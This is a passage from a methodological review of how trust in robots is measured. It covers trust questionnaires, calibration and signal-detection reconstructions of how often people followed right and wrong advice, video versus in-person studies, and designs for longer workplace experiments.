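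Ullman and Malle designed their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust for people as well as machines. They wanted separate scores for different kinds of trust, because someone can trust a colleague's skill but doubt their honesty. Malle and Ullman (2023) explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that, for the current version, 92 people sorted 41 words into groups of their own choosing. The sorting suggested five dimensions, and the questionnaire has four words for each. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20. Performance trust covers the reliable ("dependable") and the competent ("skilled"), and moral trust covers the ethical ("principled"), the transparent ("candid") and the benevolent ("kind").

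When people considered a non-humanoid robot that guides evacuations from fires, some marked "This robot is principled" as not applicable to it, or to robots in general. The share of "not applicable" answers changed when the robot was a humanoid that played games, even for items that people had said could not apply to any robot. Malle and Ullman include a "Does Not Fit" option in their questionnaire for this reason, and report that people use it more for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

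Without that option, people have to invent an answer. A worker might give a robot arm 6 out of 7 on the eight performance words and, with no better answer available, 4 on the twelve moral ones. The average is 4.8, which looks like moderate trust, although the worker thinks highly of the arm. Overall scores have held up fairly well when people skip such items, but people with different opinions can still end up with the same score.

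It helps to score performance trust and moral trust separately. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust in a small humanoid fell significantly after the robot violated people's trust, while performance trust did not (p = 0.07). Only 14 people provided usable data, so it is still quite possible that performance trust fell too. The finer division into five dimensions is less well supported, as Malle and Ullman acknowledge that scores on the dimensions often correlate above 0.5 and that statistical analyses usually find two factors instead of five.

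*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a doubt about both Schaefer's questionnaire and this one because their developers tested them largely without real interactions, for instance by having people read a sentence about a robot's behaviour and then some new information. A questionnaire that correctly measures changes in trust when people read about a robot's error may not do so as well when they experience the error themselves.

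### A rating needs something to compare it with

The main problem, which better items would not solve, is that none of these questionnaires includes the robot's performance. The faulty scout robot was right five times in six. People who heard its confidence rated their trust at 6.15 out of 7 on average, and people who heard only its verdicts rated theirs at 4.31. If 1 means "never right" and 7 means "always right", the correct rating was 1 + 6 × 5/6, or 6.0, so the first group's trust was almost exactly correct and the second group's was far too low. But nobody told participants that the scale worked this way, and the correct rating would be different for someone who used 4 to mean "about as good as most robots".

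Researchers can test calibration by asking people to estimate something measurable, such as how many of the next 100 brackets a robot arm will place correctly. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate a robot's success rate, how far it can sense and how much contact force it tolerates, then subtracting the measured values from those estimates.

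They would also report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two have different consequences and remedies. If a robot arm succeeds 80% of the time, and one worker expects 60% while another expects 100%, their average estimate is correct even though both workers are wrong. The first worker needs to see the arm succeed, while the second needs to know when it fails.

Pagliarani and colleagues take two further tests from Lee and See. Resolution is whether trust differs between more and less capable robots. A worker who expects each of two arms to succeed 75% of the time, when one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 90%, is right on average but doesn't know which arm to watch. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. Someone who has seen an arm grasp reliably may wrongly assume that it also hands parts over safely.

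When ratings and behaviour disagree, Pagliarani and colleagues favour behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people rated a home robot less reliable and trustworthy when it was plainly malfunctioning, but still did what it asked, even when this intruded on someone's privacy or could not be undone. They would therefore record, in the same sessions as the estimates, how often people intervene, override the robot, avoid it needlessly or pull away to protect themselves.

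This proposal has not yet been tested on users. Preferring behavioural measures is sound only if researchers also record whether each action was right. Ana and Ben each left 80 of 100 tasks to the arm, so their override rates would be identical.

### Recovering what compliance hides

The same problem occurred in the scout experiment. When the faulty robot stated its confidence, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in compliance, although correct decisions rose by 20 percentage points. They did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, but both rates can be estimated from their averages.

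Let h be the share of the robot's right advice that people followed, and f the share of its wrong advice that they followed. Assume that the robot was wrong in 16.7% of cases, the error rate that Wang and colleagues give. A decision is correct if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, so:

compliance = 0.833h + 0.167f

correct decisions = 0.833h + 0.167(1 − f)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes h and leaves 0.167(2f − 1). Among people who heard only the verdict, compliance was 74.2% and correct decisions were 71.9%, so 0.167(2f − 1) equals 0.023 and f is about 57%. Substituting that into the first equation gives an h of about 78%.

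| Faulty robot's message | Right advice followed (h) | Wrong advice followed (f) | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| With confidence | 96% | 28% | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| With observations | 91% | 34% | 81.5% | 87.0% |

The first two columns were reconstructed from group averages and are not published results. They suggest that stated confidence halved the share of wrong advice that people followed and led them to accept nearly all the right advice. Out of every 100 recommendations, people followed about 15 more right ones and 5 fewer wrong ones. Compliance counts every recommendation followed, right or wrong, so it rose by only 10 percentage points.

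A person could also reach the same compliance rate without using any judgement. Someone who followed a random 84.6% of the recommendations would comply as often as the group that heard how confident the robot was, but would decide correctly only 73% of the time, compared with that group's 92%.

The reconstruction assumes that putting on protective gear in a safe building counted as an incorrect decision. The results for the robot that was always right support this, because compliance and correct decisions were identical in all three of its groups. The error rate is less certain, since a failed mission sent people round the town again and may have changed the mix of right and wrong advice. But with an error rate of 15% or 20% instead of 16.7%, f still falls from 56–58% to 26–32%. The averages don't show how much individuals differed.

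A researcher could easily mistake compliance for an excellent measure in this experiment, because it had a correlation of 0.957 with correct decisions across all 140 people. Wang and colleagues explain that the robot's errors were rare. Just over half of the participants also had a robot that was never wrong, so for them complying and being correct were the same thing. If a robot were wrong half the time, someone who always followed it would show 100% compliance but make only 50% of decisions correctly.

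Trust ratings were a weaker guide. Their correlation with correct decisions was 0.512, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

### Discrimination as a single number

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, combines h and f into one measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the listener some impression of how sound it is. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sound and some right advice seems dubious. The listener follows any advice that seems sound enough.

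If both sets of impressions form bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often.

For people who heard only the verdict, z(h) is 0.76 and z(f) is 0.17, so d′ is 0.59. With stated confidence, the values are 1.74 and −0.58, so d′ is 2.32. With observations, d′ is 1.77.

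The same two values also give the bias, −½ × [z(h) + z(f)], which measures how readily people accept advice in general. It is 0 for someone with no leaning and negative for someone inclined to accept. It was −0.47 with the verdict alone, −0.58 with confidence and −0.46 with observations. On this reconstruction, the messages made people about three or four times better at telling good advice from bad but hardly changed their general willingness to accept it. That willingness was reasonable, because most of the advice was right.

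Both figures matter to someone who trains workers. A worker with a high d′ who still accepts too much needs to be more cautious, perhaps because a missed failure does more harm than the worker realises. For a worker with a d′ near 0, more caution would only replace one kind of error with another, so a better signal would help more.

The figure of 0.59 may overstate how well the people who heard only the verdict could tell right advice from wrong. The faulty robot made only one kind of mistake, declaring a dangerous building safe. Suppose that, of 100 verdicts, 33 correctly said "dangerous", 50 correctly said "safe" and 17 wrongly said "safe". A person who obeyed every "dangerous" verdict and a random 60% of the "safe" verdicts would follow 76% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. That is close to the reconstructed 78% and 57%, yet this person cannot tell a true "safe" from a false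 one. Separate figures for each kind of verdict would show whether the participants could.

The formula also breaks down if someone follows all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores slightly. A participant who saw 24 buildings got only about four wrong recommendations, so their f could be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse for researchers to learn much about that person.

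### Ratings during the task and after it

Trust changes during a task, but Rezaei Khavas notes that most experiments measure it with a questionnaire afterwards, and that people may shape their answers to suit the experimenter. Suppose a robot arm succeeds 80% of the time. A worker starts with that estimate, lowers it to 40% after seeing the arm drop a bracket, and returns to 80% by the end of the shift. A questionnaire given then would record only the final, accurate estimate, even though the worker may have spent an hour doing the arm's work by hand because they trusted it too little.

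Lewis and colleagues point out that a long questionnaire is hard to give during a task because it interrupts the work. One solution, used by Desai and colleagues, is to have people press a button whenever their trust rises or falls. Malle and Ullman offer a 10-item version of their questionnaire for repeated use, partly to keep people from filling in the same 20 items mindlessly.

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients by urgency, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. This doesn't show that any of the scores changed by the right amount, but it suggests that researchers can ask one quick question before each task instead of 20 at the end. The timing matters because people who have already seen the outcome may simply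 report what just happened.

Ratings during and after a task can give opposite results. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), some participants partnered with a robot and others with a person.

| Partner | Reliance rate | Trust rating during the task | Multi-dimensional questionnaire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.28 | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| Human | 0.22 | 3.66 | 3.31 |

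People reported more trust in the human in ratings during the task, but more trust in the robot on the questionnaire. Each group had only 33 or 34 people, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who used only the ratings might have reported the opposite conclusion from one who used only the questionnaire.

### Estimating trust from movement

Some engineers prefer to infer trust from behaviour rather than ask people about it. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to infer it from how people move beside a robot arm. The arm poured coarse salt, presented as a hazardous chemical, into a beaker that the participant was holding. Fourteen people did this 16 times each while the arm varied its speed, its distance from their body and its pouring height.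 After each new movement, they said whether it or their favourite so far promoted trust more.

A motion-tracking system recorded where people's heads pointed, how far they moved and how well their hand speed matched the robot arm's. A button detected when they lifted the beaker, which showed how quickly they reacted. A computer model used these measurements and the smoothness and curvature of the robot arm's path to predict their preference with 84% accuracy.

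That accuracy is probably an overestimate. Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial comparisons to the 210 from the experiment. Each artificial comparison took its label from the five real ones most like it, which makes it easy to predict. They describe this step before the split into training and test data, so the test probably included artificial cases. The test also doesn't show how well the model would work for a person who wasn't in its training data.

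The same behaviour also meant different things in different people. One participant focused more on the task when they preferred a movement, while another focused less. A system that treated a wandering gaze as a sign of trust would have been wrong about the first participant.

Even a perfect version of this model would not measure calibration. The labels record which of two movements people preferred, and the experiment did not vary whether the arm poured correctly, so no preference was more accurate than another. The model's stated purpose is to help robots adapt in ways that foster trust, but an arm that used it to put workers at ease would do so even when it was about to spill.

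The same objection applies to *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, which describes recordings of brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye movements from 50 people. An advantage of such recordings is that they don't interrupt the work. If a worker's estimated trust dropped just before the arm's failures and stayed high before its successes, that would be evidence that the worker could tell which attempts would fail. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether the arm succeeds and compare the outcome of each task with the recordings from that task.

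### Trusting a robot's ability and feeling close to it

A single trust score can also rise because people have grown fond of a robot. Psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, a belief that someone is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a feeling that they care about you. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *What's on your mind?*, measured both in 40 people who had three short conversations with the social robot Navel. People told the robot about a personal concern, drew a card from a "divination" deck and discussed what the card might mean. Navel was warm, used people's names and remembered earlier topics with half of the participants, while with the rest it was neutral and remembered nothing.

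Affective trust rose significantly from the first conversation (4.51) to the third (4.86), while cognitive trust did not change significantly. Ning and colleagues conclude that people judge competence early and form an emotional bond more gradually. The evidence that the two differ is weaker than this suggests, because cognitive trust may also have changed (p = 0.093), and all three conversations took place within an hour. The cards also came in the same order for everyone, so a particular card could account for some of the change.

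The warm manner had a clearer effect. Affective trust averaged 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the neutral one (p = 0.009). Cognitive trust averaged 4.63 with the warm robot and 4.30 with the neutral one. That difference was not significant (p = 0.087), although the abstract says that social cues increased both kinds of trust. If the difference is real, people thought the warm robot was more competent even though it gave essentially the same interpretations.

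People also became more certain of their trust ratings, mostly after the second conversation. The researchers had fixed the cards in advance, and people had no way to check whether the robot's readings of them were right. Being certain of a trust rating therefore doesn't make it accurate, and the certainty may simply come from familiarity.

For a robot arm, cognitive trust is the part of trust to compare with performance. If a manufacturer gives an arm a friendly voice and its total trust score rises, the manufacturer needs to know whether workers now expect the arm to drop fewer brackets or just like working with it more.

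### What an adequate report would contain

Anyone who claims that an experiment improved calibration should report at least the figures below. The last column shows how the scout experiment, one of the better ones, compares.

| What to report | What it reveals | The scout experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's success rate, for each kind of task or advice | What people's trust should match | Gives one overall error rate |
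| People's numerical estimates of that rate, with overestimates and underestimates separate | Whether overall trust is too high or too low | Has only ratings from 1 to 7 |
| How many right and wrong recommendations people got, and how many of each they followed | Discrimination and bias | Has only compliance and correct decisions |
| The result of always relying on the robot, and of never doing so | Whether people's judgement added anything | Can be worked out for always relying (about 83% correct) |
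| Measurements at several points in the task | Whether trust keeps up with changes | Measured after each mission but reported as an average |

Most of this takes little extra work. The third row requires no new measurements, since any researcher who can calculate compliance and correct decisions already has the counts. Researchers can add a trust questionnaire and score its performance items separately, but it cannot replace any of the rows. They should also state how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because a worker who rejects many good brackets to avoid one crushed finger may be behaving sensibly.

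The hard part is getting enough failures. Twenty wrong recommendations per person would allow a rough individual estimate of f, but an arm that rarely fails could take weeks to produce that many. Researchers could pool data from many workers, but this hides the differences between them. They could also plant harmless errors, such as a bracket with the wrong number of holes, but planting many would lower the success rate that workers are supposed to be estimating. Researchers would then have to compare workers' trust with the new rate instead of the arm's usual one.

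## Do findings from videos and simulations hold beside a real robot?

Even a good measure of reliance applies only to the situation in which researchers used it, and in many robot studies participants only look at a screen. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), for example, people watched ten clips of a moving robot, each about ten seconds long, and after each one rated how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people. According to *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021), most studies of human-robot interaction use pictures or videos, although psychologists have found that attitudes based on direct experience better predict later behaviour.

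### What changes at the bench

A robot arm can't injure someone who is watching it on video. A worker beside a real arm might pay more attention to its pauses, because ignoring one could lead to injury. The danger could also make the pauses matter less, if a nervous worker checks everything the arm does anyway.

Risk may also lower trust in general. Frederiksen (2026), in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, tested a talking robot that guides people through a wiring repair. Trust averaged 5.74 when people connected the wires on a screen, but 4.87 when 20 people handled real wires and clips (p = 0.037). Frederiksen suggests perceived risk played a part. But the two versions were tested in separate studies, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

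Danger may have had the opposite effect in Robinette's evacuation experiments. People who had seen a robot fail were more willing to follow it in a smoke-filled hallway than online. In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Robinette says the researchers had expected people not to follow a robot that had already proven untrustworthy.

A viewer also has nothing to do except judge the robot. A worker who is tightening a screw may not see an arm hesitate, which should weaken most signals that depend on motion. A full stop might be an exception, because the worker can hear the motors go quiet without looking up. The worker may also resent a pause because it holds up the work.

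Camera angle also affects how much of a robot's movement people see. Reinhardt and Bengler point out in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* that people can see the whole path of a straight movement only from the side or from above. A gripper's 5 cm retreat is clear in a clip filmed from the side, but a worker facing the arm may barely notice it. In their experiment, 50 people in virtual reality set how far a mobile robot should back away to show that it was yielding. The viewpoint had only a weak effect on the distance they chose, but they wanted larger robots to back away further. A retreat that looks right on a small arm may therefore be too short on a large one.

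### When an effect shrinks in person

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, tested whether a robot's social behaviour affects how much of a mind people think it has. People who watched the small humanoid Nao on video rated a sociable version 0.60 points higher than an unsociable one on a five-point scale. When 99 other people played a puzzle game with the real robot, the gap was 0.19 points and not significant. A written description that made Nao sound more or less capable of thought also significantly changed ratings online but not in person.

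The researchers suggest that whatever they vary stands out on video because a video shows only part of an interaction, while someone sitting opposite the robot has much more information. They doubt that the game just distracted people, partly because participants read the description before the game began. But the gap may have been smaller in person by chance, since it did not differ significantly from the gap on video (p = 0.107).

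Other effects have held up with real robots. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people videos of a robot that needed help to get through a door, filmed from the viewpoint of someone meeting it. A test with 26 people who met the real robot confirmed the online findings about how socially intelligent it seemed and how willing people were to help. Van den Brule and colleagues' warning gestures also worked with a real Nao robot.

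In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined studies that compared physical robots with versions on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant average difference in how humanlike or socially present the robots seemed, or in how engaged people were. They did not analyse trust, and other evidence on it is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites one study in which people trusted a robot and its virtual counterpart about equally, and healthcare research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet.

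A signal can affect viewers and workers differently even if both groups give the same average rating. Suppose viewers rate a smooth arm at 6 and a pausing arm at 4, while workers rate both at 5. Both groups average 5, but the pause lowers only the viewers' ratings.

### The same arm live and on video

Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, showed the same people the same arm movements in both settings. The arm moved a piece in Geister, a board game in which players hide which of their pieces they want to protect and which they want their opponent to capture. In the standard version, the arm moved slowly and stopped for two seconds before lifting the piece and again before releasing it. Each of six variants either sped up one movement or cut one stop to 0.2 seconds.

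Ten people compared each variant with the standard version, watching the real arm in one part of the study and recordings in the other. The table shows how the arm's timing affected their ratings.

| Timing | Real arm | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approach | More confident (p < 0.1) | No clear effect |
| Longer stop before lifting | More intelligent (p < 0.05) | No clear effect |
| Faster lift | No clear effect | More confident (p < 0.1) |
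| Faster placement | More rushed (p < 0.1) | More rushed (p < 0.1) |
| Faster withdrawal | More humanlike (p < 0.1) and more lifelike (p < 0.05) | More as if it wanted the piece captured (p < 0.05) |

Tashiro and colleagues conclude that people respond more strongly to a robot's timing when the robot is physically present. The evidence for this is very weak. Each setting had 42 comparisons, from seven ratings for each of six variants. If timing had no effect, about four of the 42 would fall below p = 0.1 by chance, including about two below 0.05. The real arm produced five results below 0.1, including two below 0.05, and the video produced three, including one below 0.05. Only the "rushed" result appeared in both settings.

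Some of these effects may be real, but ten people are too few to show which. A paired comparison of ten people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. The researchers also don't report testing one setting directly against the other or varying which setting people saw first. If the videos came second, people may have been less interested by then.

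If Tashiro and colleagues' result for the longer stop is real, it contrasts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that an arm seemed less competent when it paused while carrying a cup. The timing of the stop may explain the difference. A stop before the arm lifts a piece can look thoughtful, because the arm could still be deciding which piece to move or how to grip it. People may assume that an arm already carrying something has made its decision, so a stop at that point suggests trouble. A strategy game also leads people to expect thought. But the two studies used different ratings, and Tashiro and colleagues compared a long stop only with a short one, not with no stop at all.

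A worker who sees a robot arm stop above a bracket may think it is deliberating carefully when its camera can't tell two brackets apart. Copying human timing would not necessarily prevent this misunderstanding. Tashiro and colleagues asked eight men to move a piece as if they wanted to lose it, and most paused longer before lifting it. When the robot did the same, it seemed more intelligent instead.

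### When feedback helped during shared work

In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Biton, Cohen and Shoval, 2026), 80 students worked with a real robot arm on two tasks. In one, the student and the arm took turns adding blocks to a wooden tower. In the other, they guided a ball along a path at the same time. The student controlled one direction, and the arm controlled the other by pulling a string.

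The students received spoken cues, signals on a screen, both, or no feedback. The ball task also had a version that projected instructions and the robot's intentions onto the work surface.

When students took turns with the arm, they finished fastest with no feedback. When they and the arm worked simultaneously, richer feedback made them faster, and projection was best. This makes sense because a student taking turns can see that the arm has placed its block and gains nothing from hearing "Now it's your turn". In the simultaneous ball task, an arrow pointing left can arrive in time to change what the student is doing, and projection lets the student keep watching the ball.

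The study also included three kinds of planned failure: the arm stopped with a fault, gave late or contradictory information, or made a safe but unexpected movement. The failures reduced trust. Stopping mainly made the arm seem less reliable, while unexpected movements made people feel the least safe. Richer feedback saved the most time after unexpected movements.

Biton and colleagues report that students trusted the robot arm more when it combined speech and screen signals than when it used only one, and that combined feedback helped trust recover after errors. They give no averages or test statistics, so the size of these effects is unknown. They also don't report whether students relied on the arm at the right moments. Much of the feedback was about what to do next rather than how sure the robot was, so the results are better evidence about when and where to display a signal than about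 the value of stated confidence.

### A robot that fails without a script

The researchers in that experiment decided when the arm failed. The same is true in Wizard of Oz studies, where hidden operators can also understand a mumbled question and keep the conversation going, which an autonomous robot may not manage.

In a pilot study for *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau had 29 people solve two puzzles with Misty, a small mobile robot that handled the whole conversation itself, without a hidden operator. In the first puzzle, people had to identify one of 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. In the second, they could ask it for help with technical records, but Misty didn't know the answer.

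With some participants, Misty followed a responsive policy, offering encouragement and help when they seemed stuck or frustrated. With the others, it followed a neutral policy and gave little help unless they asked. Speech recognition failed so badly in five sessions that the main analysis covers only the other 24 people.

| Average result | Responsive (14 people) | Neutral (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
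| Trust, industrial robot questionnaire (0 to 100) | 67 | 39 |
| Trust, Schaefer's questionnaire (0 to 100) | 77 | 59 |
| Answers correct | 66% | 60% |

Both differences in trust were significant, but the difference in accuracy was not, so the responsive robot seems to have increased trust without improving performance. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, because the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one. It also helped 9 of 14 people find the suspect, compared with 3 of 10 for the neutral robot, but the sample was so small that even this large difference could be chance.

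Without the five failed sessions, and after adjustment for people's attitudes to robots and their native language, Heron and Lau found that the responsive policy raised trust by about 15 points on one questionnaire and 13 on the other. With those sessions included, the estimate fell to about 7 points on each, and zero was plausible for both. The robot can't adapt to people when it can't make out what they are saying. Heron and Lau acknowledge that leaving these sessions out may have exaggerated the benefit, because the robot's policy could have affected how often conversations broke down. Assignment was also not fully random, since replacements for people who missed their sessions took the next free slot.

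Nearly a quarter of exchanges broke down, even in the 24 usable sessions. Misty could also make mistakes that sounded like ordinary answers. It sometimes treated "orange hair" as different from "red hair", so a person could rule out the right suspect after a confident "no". The robot expressed no doubt because it did not detect the misunderstanding.

A Wizard of Oz study can easily miss this problem, because the person who triggers the failure also controls the warning. If an arm fails at 20 of 100 tasks, a hidden operator could make it pause before exactly those 20, and a worker who took over at every pause would make no errors. The same worker would make 10 errors with the imperfect pauses of the arm from the earlier examples. Always relying on the arm leads to 20 errors, so the staged pauses would prevent 20 errors and the imperfect ones 10, making pausing look twice as useful as it is.

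Wizard of Oz studies are still useful because they let researchers give everyone the same failure at the same moment, whereas Heron and Lau's participants each had a different conversation. These studies can show how people respond to an accurate warning, but not whether a robot can give one.

### From clips to weeks of shared work

To find out which results carry over, researchers could have people work beside an autonomous arm for four weeks and film it from the workers' eye level. The arm would pause when its confidence is low for half the workers and always move smoothly for the rest. Other people would then judge the same kinds of task under easier conditions.

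| Group | Robot | Own task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | Video | None | One session |
| Busy viewers | Video | Fitting brackets | One session |
| Observers | Real arm | None | One session |
| Workers | Real arm | Fitting brackets | Four weeks |

Before the outcome of each attempt was clear, everyone would choose whether to rely on the arm or step in, and would lose pay for a wrong choice. Viewers would choose by pressing a button. The researchers would record how often people relied on the arm when it was about to succeed and when it was about to fail, then compare these rates between the pausing arm and the smooth one in each group.

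If pauses helped people who only watched the video but not those who also had another task, divided attention would be the likely reason. A difference between video viewers and people who watched the robot in person would suggest that its physical presence matters. Comparing the workers' first week with their fourth would show whether the effect of the pauses lasts.

Videos could be useful even if the effects differed in size from those beside a real robot. If researchers tested several signals this way and the ones that helped viewers most also helped workers most, designers could compare new signals on video and try only the best with a real robot. If the rankings differed, designers who relied on video might install the wrong signal.
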